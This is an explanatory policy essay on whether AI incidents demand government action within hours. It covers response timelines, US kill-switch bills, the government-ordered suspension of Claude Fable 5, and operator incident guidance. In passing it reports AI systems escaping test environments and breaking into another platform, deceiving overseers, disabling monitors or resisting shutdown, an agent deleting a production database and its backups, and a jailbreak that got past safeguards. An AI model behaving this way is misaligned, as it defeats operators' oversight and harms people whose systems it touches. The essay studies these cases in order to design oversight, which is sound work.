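# Whether AI incidents require government action within hours

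## What the claim says and which clocks it depends on

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, because it acted outside its limits or because someone stole it or aimed it at a target. Some researchers and lawmakers believe the worst incidents would leave a government only hours to respond, and they want officials to have emergency powers in advance. In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a powerful AI system. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that its experimental models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). In Britain, 11 members of Parliament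 have backed a power to switch off data centres in an AI emergency, but the government has not endorsed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. China's emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

The time available for government action is less settled than the phrase "within hours" suggests. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that speeds up AI research until nobody can control it. The paper recommends that the US government halt the system's development, secure the model and convene experts within 48 hours of the warning signs. It also says that in an emergency the government "may only have days or weeks". Both figures are judgements about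 invented scenarios, not measurements.

One matter of vocabulary affects every recent American document on the subject. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning as the existing legal definition of AI. An "SI agent" in a federal document is therefore an AI agent, and the word "super" implies nothing about how capable it is. (The order also calls for a proposed new legal definition within 60 days, so the equivalence may not last.)

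### Three claims in one

In its strongest usable form, the case for acting within hours makes three assertions:

1. Some AI incidents do irreversible harm within hours.
2. Only a government can prevent that harm.
3. The normal procedure by which governments act is too slow to prevent it.

Together, these three claims make a good argument for emergency orders, which are binding government instructions to restrict or stop an AI system, issued without the usual procedure. But each claim can be true while the other two are false, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

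A statute takes months to pass whatever its subject, but that delay does damage only when the harm happens faster and nobody else can stop it. Suppose a company's AI system starts deleting customers' files and finishes within the hour. The harm is fast and permanent, but the company runs the machines and can switch them off, so the government doesn't need to act. Now suppose a developer keeps selling a model that its customers misuse month after month, and refuses to withdraw it. Perhaps only a government can make the developer stop, but waiting a few weeks for hearings would add little harm.

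Irreversible harm can also be slow. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes among its catastrophic cases a society that has depended on AI systems for so long that it has lost the skills to survive without them. No emergency order would help in that case, however quickly the government issued it.

The assertion that only a government can prevent the harm also has two parts. The first is that the operator (the company or body that runs the AI system or the computers involved) cannot or will not act. In one scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the company's leaders refuse their own safety team's request for a pause, which is a very clear case for outside intervention. The second is that a government *could* prevent the harm, which people tend to assume. In their scenario of a stolen model, Wasil and colleagues concede that the government would have few options after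 the theft, and they put most of the effort into preventing it. When nobody can undo a harm, there is a strong reason to act quickly before it happens but much less reason to hurry afterwards.

### The incidents in question

Three kinds of incident dominate the argument.

- **Theft of model weights.** The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and time might matter because whoever copies them can run the model and nobody can recall the copy.
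- **An AI agent outside human control.** An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human supervision, and time might matter because it can go on acting, and perhaps gain new access, for as long as it runs.
- **An AI-driven cyberattack.** Here people direct an AI system against somebody else's computers, and time might matter because the software may find and use weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them.

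In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and the actions need not affect anyone outside the company. Examples include making an unauthorised payment and moving physical machinery without permission. The agencies call an event a near-miss if the limits held but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk that they would not.

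Most of the difficulty comes from the word "uninstructed". If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies regard the agent as instructed and the criminal's trick as the primary cause. The same break-in can therefore count as a control incident or an ordinary attack, depending on whether someone instructed the agent, which may take days to establish.

Loss of control, the more serious term, means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Gruetzemacher adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, uses a looser definition, under which human oversight fails to adequately constrain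 an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. If an agent escapes its limits and an engineer shuts it down ten minutes later, it has caused a control incident, but whether this was also a loss of control is debatable under the RAND definition, and the stricter definition rules it out.

During those ten minutes, nobody may know which of the two they are looking at. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) starts from the problem that policymakers don't share a definition of "loss of control". A government that wants to act within hours has to settle the threshold beforehand or argue about it during the incident.

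### From onset to effect

Six events take place from the start of an incident to the point where a government changes the incident's course: onset, detection, attribution, notification, decision and effect. Each clock measures the time from one event to the next. Public argument is mostly about the decision, which may well take the least time.

Onset is the first harmful or unauthorised act, and investigators often establish when it happened only in hindsight. Detection is when anyone first notices the incident. The time between them is the **detection lag**, and no official can shorten it once an incident has begun. Late detection is among the main findings in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

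Attribution means working out which system is acting, who runs it and whose instructions it is following. Doing this well takes time. The federal guidance, which The National Law Review summarises, asks companies to have humans verify the key facts, to cross-check those facts with AI models from outside the suspected model's family, and to check whether similar agents were involved.

Notification is the moment a government learns of the incident. The **notification lag** runs from when the operator notices the incident to when the government is told, so it overlaps with attribution whenever a company investigates before reporting. The delay can continue after the report arrives. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who receives an alarming report and does not know whom to tell, or who tells a superior without the background to see why it matters. In both cases the government has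 formally been notified, but the information has not reached anyone able to act on it.

The government must then decide whether to act. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, and would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible triggers. Some are behaviours, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, which officials could in principle act on before anyone was harmed. Another is unintended AI conduct that has caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, so a government that waited for that trigger would be too late to prevent that initial harm.

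Effect comes last, when something in the world changes. Under the American bill, officials would rely on the company to carry out the order "as soon as practicable". The British proposal would have ministers give data centres as much notice as possible, so that operators could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. There are good reasons for this safeguard, but it takes time.

Not every response has to pass through all these stages. A circuit breaker is a rule fixed in advance that halts activity automatically when a measured threshold is crossed, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too far. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, in which several AI systems might interact too quickly for people to intervene. He prefers deliberate, authorised escalation against a system that works to defeat its overseers. People decide on a circuit breaker months before the onset, and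 the halt does not wait for attribution. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says international bodies can similarly prepare crisis protocols in advance and use them without waiting for states to agree. If normal procedure is too slow, a government can therefore decide faster or decide earlier, and only deciding faster requires anyone to judge an unfolding incident in a hurry.

### The response window

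The **response window** is the time between detecting an incident and the point after which a given action no longer reduces the harm. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent gets into a hospital group's network and starts deleting the archive of patient records at a steady rate that would erase all of it in 48 hours. The hospital group has no other copy, and only a government order will get the archive disconnected. The table shows three versions of this case, with times in hours since the deletion began.

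| Version | Someone notices | Government learns | Officials decide | Archive goes offline | Records saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection | 168 | 170 | 170.5 | 171.5 | None |
| Slow effect | 40 | 42 | 42.5 | 52.5 | None |
| Slow decision | 4 | 6 | 34 | 36 | A quarter |

When detection is late, officials decide in half an hour but save nothing, because the chance to act passed five days before anyone noticed the incident. When the response is slow to take effect, they decide just as quickly, but technicians need ten hours to disconnect the archive, and the last record is lost before they finish. Officials save something only in the case where they deliberate for 28 hours.

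The window for action is the time until the harm is complete, minus the detection lag. An action can help only if attribution, notification, decision and effect together take less time than that. In the slow-effect version, these steps took 12.5 hours and the window was 8 hours. Speeding up a decision can save at most the time the decision takes, which here was half an hour, so the archive would still have gone offline four hours too late even if the decision had been instant.

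Real harm seldom builds up at an even rate. If the agent had deleted the most valuable records first, disconnecting the archive at hour 36 would have saved much less than a quarter of the archive's value, and the case for a quicker decision would be stronger.

The hospital example also shows that each action has its own window, so an incident has no single deadline for the government. Disconnecting the archive is useful until hour 48. Cancelling the password that the agent stole may be useful for only a few minutes, until the agent creates its own account. Investigators can copy the activity logs until the system overwrites them, perhaps a month later. A warning to other hospitals is useful while they have the same weakness. Parliament could take a year to pass a new law on hospital security with little harm, unless another agent arrived in the meantime. Containment, investigation and remediation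 (stopping an incident, explaining it and repairing the damage) therefore need separate timetables.

One action can also allow more time for another. Once the archive is offline, the investigators gain weeks, provided that it stays offline. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before anyone has removed the threat returns everyone to the original situation. The American bill would allow partial steps of this kind, such as cutting a system's computing power or disabling a single capability, before a full shutdown.

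People who accept all of this still disagree about who should act in the first hours. Some want government action within hours because they think the time to respond is sometimes so short, and some operators so unable or unwilling to act, that officials need the authority to issue emergency orders at once. Others would leave the first hours to operators and automatic controls because they think whoever runs the system is best placed to notice the trouble and stop it, and that the government's work mostly begins afterwards. A third group worries about manufactured urgency, a deadline that somebody asserts or exaggerates to obtain powers or consent that people might refuse if they had time to deliberate.

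## The case for government action within hours

Governments prepare for terrorist attacks, wars and pandemics without knowing when the next one will come or what form it will take. Wasil and colleagues think they should prepare for AI emergencies in the same way. They want a permanent AI emergency response unit, a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency, auditors stationed inside AI companies, agreed triggers for starting a response, and regular drills. Governments would do nearly all of this work in the years before an emergency. Hours matter later, when an official has to decide whether to stop something and needs the legal power to do it.

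### Where the hours come from

The loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues moves quickly because AI systems speed up the research that improves them. The company's previous system had already made its research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggest the new one could make it ten times faster. Tests show that the new system can almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it.

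Wasil and colleagues' recommendation that the government halt the system within 48 hours has some logic. In their scenario, research moves at ten times the ordinary pace, so 48 hours allows 20 days' worth of research and a week's delay allows 70. But the factor of ten is part of a scenario they wrote, and it gives no reason to prefer 48 hours to 24 or 96. The 48-hour deadline is best read as a claim that weeks would be too slow. They claim only that their assumptions are plausible, and they accept that the threats would be considerably less likely if all of them were false.

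*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more formal deadline. Before releasing a leading AI system, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose, for example, an unacceptable risk of a large cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency would then coordinate emergency containment if appropriate.

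Ortega justifies each part of this scheme by comparing it to American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The comparison rests on the claim that the worst accidents in all these fields, and in AI, could kill thousands of people within months. That is a good reason to have some such regime, but it doesn't show whether the government needs to hear within a day or a week. One of his examples, a cyberattack that brings down an electricity grid within hours, is much faster. A company could report that attack within the required 24 hours and the grid would already be down. The deadline limits the notification lag, but is little guide to how long containment would remain useful.

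The other works give even less support for a specific number of hours. The published summary of RAND's report by Somani and colleagues contains no figure in hours. It recommends that AI developers prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures, but its recommendations for governments are slower tasks, such as agreeing on a definition of loss of control, considering mandatory reporting and protecting whistleblowers.

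*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) mostly covers what happens before an emergency. The paper, the later version of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, compares this focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Developers would commit in advance to specific safety measures and would have to take them once tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. The paper mentions hours only when describing reporting deadlines in laws made by others.

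Gruetzemacher comes closest to a claim about speed. He suggests that some losses of control could happen faster than humans make decisions, but he gives no figure. If he is right, emergency orders could also be too slow, because a cabinet secretary has to decide to issue them.

For a system that works against its overseers, Gruetzemacher proposes measures in three classes of severity. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating the system. The next include shutting down parts of a network and denying the system computing power. In the most severe class, governments would cut off electricity and industrial production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. He warns that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. That choice seems too serious to make in an afternoon. He wants governments to invest beforehand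 in backup food, medicine and power supplies, partly so that leaders would be less afraid to authorise a necessary shutdown.

Hours could still be the right scale even though nobody has calculated a figure. Nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control, so nobody has been able to measure how fast one unfolds.

### Why operators might not be enough

People who hold this view doubt that operators will always act, and the first reason is commercial. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the developer sees the alarming test results and isn't sure that its safeguards are sufficient. It still puts the system to work inside the company because it fears that a less careful competitor will build something similar and overtake it. Executives could reason this way without being reckless, since a company that stops alone bears all the disadvantages. The world may be no safer if its competitor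 carries on, whereas a government can tell both companies to stop.

Some supporters of shutdown laws make nearly the opposite argument about incentives. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. If so, companies have a good reason to build an off switch even if no law requires it. But a company with an excellent off switch may still hesitate to use it while its rivals are gaining.

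The second reason is that an incident may spread beyond the operator's premises. A company can switch off its own computers, but not a stolen copy of its model or an agent that has copied itself to somebody else's machines. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power stations as the infrastructure a runaway system would depend on, and the developer owns only a little of it. Several companies' models may also share a weakness, which is why Ortega would let the agency require all relevant developers to make a repair after one of them had an incident.

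Third, some powers belong only to states. A government can compel a cloud provider to cut off a customer, seize servers, use its intelligence services to find out who has a stolen model, and ask another government to act against machines on its territory. A company can ask a cloud provider for help, and may well get it, but can't require it. I expect this argument to hold up longest, because it applies even when every company behaves well.

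These powers work at different speeds. An order to a domestic cloud provider could take effect the same day, while a request to an unfriendly government might take weeks or fail. Gruetzemacher expects containing an entrenched system to require either cooperation between states or violations of their sovereignty. Wasil and colleagues want governments to set up channels for urgent AI warnings now, so that officials don't have to find the right person to call during an emergency.

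### The two American bills

On 23 July 2026, members of the US House introduced two bills that would allow emergency orders for AI: the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, section 8). Both are still proposals. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed on 9 September that the House had referred that bill to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no further action.

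| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk" exists |
| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days, renewable, for a final one |
| First route of objection | Petition to the same secretary within 48 hours | Hearing before an officer whom the secretary designates |
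| Civil penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day for each violation |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. These companies would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users, or suspend a particular account. In an emergency, the secretary could order any of these steps if the order was proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model weights and activity records, and officials would check that it had obeyed.

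A company that objected could petition the secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to rule, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that petitioned at the last moment could therefore wait a week for an answer from the official who ordered the shutdown. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Requiring the company to comply before its objection is decided makes sense if a model is destroying a hospital's records, but a mistaken order would harm the company and its customers until it was lifted.

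The bill is less useful before an incident. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises it in the sponsors' press release for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" does appear in the draft of 13 July that Lieu's office published, but in a passage on the graduated controls that companies might have to maintain. The power to give orders begins only when the secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred". Some covered incidents need not involve any harm, but a well-founded warning would not be enough. (Nor would the secretary necessarily hear of an incident quickly, since companies would have 15 days to report it.)

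It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, although Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to that incident. The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in a test when they escaped. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults, and the bill says that it must take place in a controlled environment. The exclusion may therefore have ended when the models got out, which would make what they did next a loss-of-control scenario, defined in the bill as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. But the whole episode could also count as "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The first interpretation seems better, because a break-in at another company is hardly part of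 a controlled test. However, a company's lawyers could argue for the second, and the secretary would need an answer before giving an order. Stating in the bill that the exclusion ends when a system leaves the test environment would remove most of this uncertainty.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow earlier action. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". The definition doesn't specify a number of hours or days, so the secretary would have to judge how close a risk must be to count as imminent.

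According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the secretary could suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company. The secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip both if the risk was too imminent. No court could halt a provisional order before the secretary issued a final one. An emergency that leaves only hours to respond is a good reason to act without a judge on the first day, but a much weaker reason on the fortieth, when a court would have had time to hear the case.

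Both bills are aimed mainly at developers, who can already switch off their own models. They do less about copies on other people's computers, where a company most needs a government's help. The British proposal for shutting down data centres suits that problem better, because a stolen model still needs hardware to run on. It is also cruder, because one data centre may serve many unrelated customers, who would lose their service too. A British order would not reach a copy running abroad.

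### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already forced a leading AI model offline in about a day, without either bill. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses and which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards to block such uses. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got round its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and spoke to the Treasury Secretary the same day.

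According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. The government took roughly a day to go from warning to decision, and access ended less than five hours after the directive.

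Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened that day. A senior White House official said that "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. The Anthropic source told Herrera and Nolan that the government gave no sign before the ultimatum that it considered Fable a national security threat. Another official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

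Whichever account is right, Anthropic did not withdraw the model when officials asked, which supports the argument that governments can't always rely on operators to stop. But Anthropic's stated reason was that the danger was minor, and it had some evidence for this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software weaknesses. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. If the tests are right, the shutdown removed very little danger, because anyone who wanted this help could get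 it from a model that was still online.

Fixing the problem took much longer than stopping it. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks risky requests, and reports that it stops the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after it had gone offline.

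The episode also weakens the claim that existing procedures are too slow. Officials used an existing law, and they had been considering it for some time. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was even released. But officials lacked a secure legal basis. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed export controls for publicly available AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, found that some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. On this evidence, a new law would do more to make government action legitimate than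 to speed it up.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have given officials the authority to act against Fable 5. Lieu's office says that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against the model, and that the bill addresses this problem. But a jailbreak that researchers find and report doesn't fit the bill's definition of a covered incident. The model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused mass casualties, and it was helping a user rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The FRONTIER Act would have given officials more leeway. It would have let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a catastrophe was impending, and Anthropic could not have asked a court to stop that order until a final order followed.

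## The case for leaving the first hours to operators and automatic controls

When the government ordered Claude Fable 5 offline, officials could not shut it down themselves, so Anthropic's staff had to carry out the order. People who would leave the first hours of an incident to operators think this is typical. They agree that some incidents need a response within hours, or even seconds. But the operator holds the activity logs, the passwords and the off switch, so a government order usually amounts to telling the operator to use them.

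### Who holds the means to act

An operator acting on its own needs time only to decide and to disconnect the system. If the government orders the disconnection, the operator must first notify officials and the officials must decide, and then the same engineers do the same work. An order therefore saves time only if the operator would otherwise have hesitated for longer than those two steps take. For example, if a company informs an agency two hours after noticing an incident and officials take four hours to decide, their order speeds up containment only if the company would have hesitated for more than six hours.

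Operators are also more likely to know what they can switch off without stopping everything else. Japan's AI safety institute warns that failing to grasp the scope of an AI incident could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". An outside agency usually knows less about the system than the company does, so it is more likely to make this mistake. The directive against Fable 5, for instance, ended up cutting off American users whom it didn't name, although officials had wanted the whole model down.

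AI incidents are also too numerous for any agency to help respond in the first hours of each one. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an AI agent. Chris Harris, an executive at the security company DTEX, told IT Brew that the government lacks the resources to help private companies at the necessary scale.

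One of these incidents happened at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. An agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands. A compulsory confirmation step might have saved the database, but a minister with emergency powers would have learned of the deletion too late to prevent it.

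### What the October 2026 guidance asks of operators

The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA assigns nearly all the work of the first hours to operators. It contains ten practices in five stages. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt it.

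| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. Get staff and procedures ready |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect and analyse evidence; 6. Shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Inform the public |

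Most of the automation is in the first and sixth practices. The operator writes a policy that sets a response for each defined scenario, and builds software to enforce it. According to The National Law Review, the affected agent's run should then stop automatically and similar agents should pause. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that the wider pause depends on the incident's severity, which is one reason the agencies want operators to agree on a severity score beforehand.

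The shutdown policy should also cover monitors that fail or that someone has tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under such a rule, an agent that disabled its monitor would be shut down instead of gaining time to act unobserved.

Other controls limit what an agent can do before anything stops it. Operators should give it only the access its task requires, run it on single-use machines where possible, and restrict its network traffic to approved destinations. Operators should still expect agents to find and exploit gaps frequently, so the agencies don't treat any of these barriers as sufficient.

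Software can stop an agent at any hour, but restarting it is deliberately much slower. According to The National Law Review's summary of the conditions, the operator rebuilds the system from verified copies, fixes or reports the weaknesses that the agent exploited, and checks that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The operator also has to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. Senior leaders then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before approving the agent's return.

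Notifying the government is ninth of the guidance's ten practices, after recovery. The agencies want operators to consult all ten throughout an incident, so the order is not a timetable, and The National Law Review also interprets reporting as continuous. But the guidance sets no compulsory deadline of its own. The agencies ask operators to meet their existing legal reporting duties and share further details voluntarily. In November 2026 only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A company with no other duty to report could therefore contain an incident, repair its systems and restart its agents before any official heard about it.

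### Incidents that outrun human responders

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. Participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to the workshop report, NIST IR 8621. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's conclusion that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST plans to update its main incident-response guidance but has set no deadline.

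The warning that AI incidents may unfold within minutes is a judgement, and it doesn't establish how often they move that fast. If it is right, emergency orders would come too late, and so would any company response that depends on waking an engineer. Only an automatic rule, like a stock exchange's circuit breaker, would work in the first minutes.

A rule for containing an AI agent has to cover everything the agent can use. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports participants' concern that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent with access to several tools and connected services. For instance, an agent with credentials for a company's email and payment accounts may be able to keep sending messages and money from another machine until someone cancels the credentials. The participants therefore recommended basing containment procedures on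 the agent's permissions.

A rule that halts systems too readily also does damage. A false alarm during a test wastes some computing time, but one that halts an agent scheduling hospital operations could delay treatment. In slides for the workshop, Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon Web Services' customers respond to incidents, recommends that each organisation work out in advance what it can isolate without breaking its service and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. He writes that the teams that respond well "aren't faster" but did this work beforehand.

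### Measures short of a shutdown

An operator that can only run a system or kill it will hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, had earlier proposed a wider range of "deployment corrections", steps that a developer could take after releasing a model. Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, describes the options:

- block particular users, or admit only users the developer has vetted
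- limit how often people can use the model
- disable a particular capability
- forbid certain uses, such as running critical infrastructure
- withdraw the model altogether

In Neilon's example, hackers use a model to help them attack essential services. The developer blocks them if it can identify them. If it can't, it allows only vetted users to access the model, and it may also limit the rate of use and disable risky cyber functions. These steps are less disruptive than a full shutdown, so a developer can take them sooner and on weaker evidence. They do almost nothing about models whose weights are public, because anyone can run a copy without going through the developer.

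Neilon complained in December 2024 that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. Parts of the IAPS approach have since appeared in practice and in legislation, whether or not IAPS inspired them. Anthropic returned Mythos 5 to selected organisations first, although the government had made the decision to withdraw it. The AI Kill Switch Act requires developers to be able to suspend single accounts. The October 2026 guidance includes agreed triggers and regular drills, but it deals mainly with training and testing, whereas IAPS was concerned with models already released to customers.

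### Where operators fall short

Operators can't use an off switch in time if they haven't noticed the problem. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, reports on two critical infrastructure organisations that asked CISA to attack them as a test. At one, CISA's team broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved into other systems, and the security staff never flagged it. The other organisation caught and isolated the first intrusion. Organisations that volunteer for such a test may well be more careful than the average operator.

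CISA learned on 15 May 2026, when a reporter asked about it, that keys to its own cloud systems were in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that the researcher who found the keys had already sent nine emails without getting an answer. CISA had no plan for this kind of incident and wrote one midway through, and replacing the keys took longer than it expected. CISA was the operator here, so the episode counts against relying on operators. But it also gives little reason to think that officials would do better in the first hours of someone else's incident.

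An operator may also notice the problem and prefer not to stop. The October guidance doesn't remove this risk, because it is voluntary and leaves the decision to restart with senior leaders, who have the most to lose commercially from a long pause.

Other operators are willing to act but can't stop the harm themselves. ExecutiveGov notes that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records and the means of repair. A business that runs an agent on someone else's model might need a supplier's help in the middle of the night. The workshop's participants wanted contracts to settle this beforehand, with audit rights and a duty to give notice of incidents. A contract can't bind a thief who has copied the model, so the government's power to compel people outside the contract still matters in that case.

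The people an agent attacks are in a worse position. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves them dangerously exposed. The guidance tells the agent's operator to accept reports from outsiders and to notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised. But the operator can notify victims only after it learns of the incident. Until then, a victim may have to defend its network without knowing that the attacker is an escaped test agent or whom to call to have it switched off. This is a gap in the case for relying on operators, because the first company to notice the attack may have no contact with the company that can stop it.

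### Government's part before the incident

The best reply to these objections is that a government can set and test the controls in advance. CISA's exercise did this on a small scale by revealing that security staff were blind before a real attacker could take advantage of it. The agency and its foreign partners are also assessing whether critical infrastructure operators can isolate their systems and recover. Matthew Rogers, a CISA expert quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, said, "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work".

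In October 2026, Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked the Trump administration to mandate AI safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape their test environments (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). China might be able to combine developers' safety measures with government emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* finds that the measures developers plan in advance closely match the prevention and warning phases of the country's emergency framework.

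Rules made before an incident can also take years to come into force. In 2022, Congress passed a law to make critical infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. More than four years later, on 11 November 2026, the rule needed to put it into effect was still awaiting White House approval, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A requirement for working off switches may take about as long.

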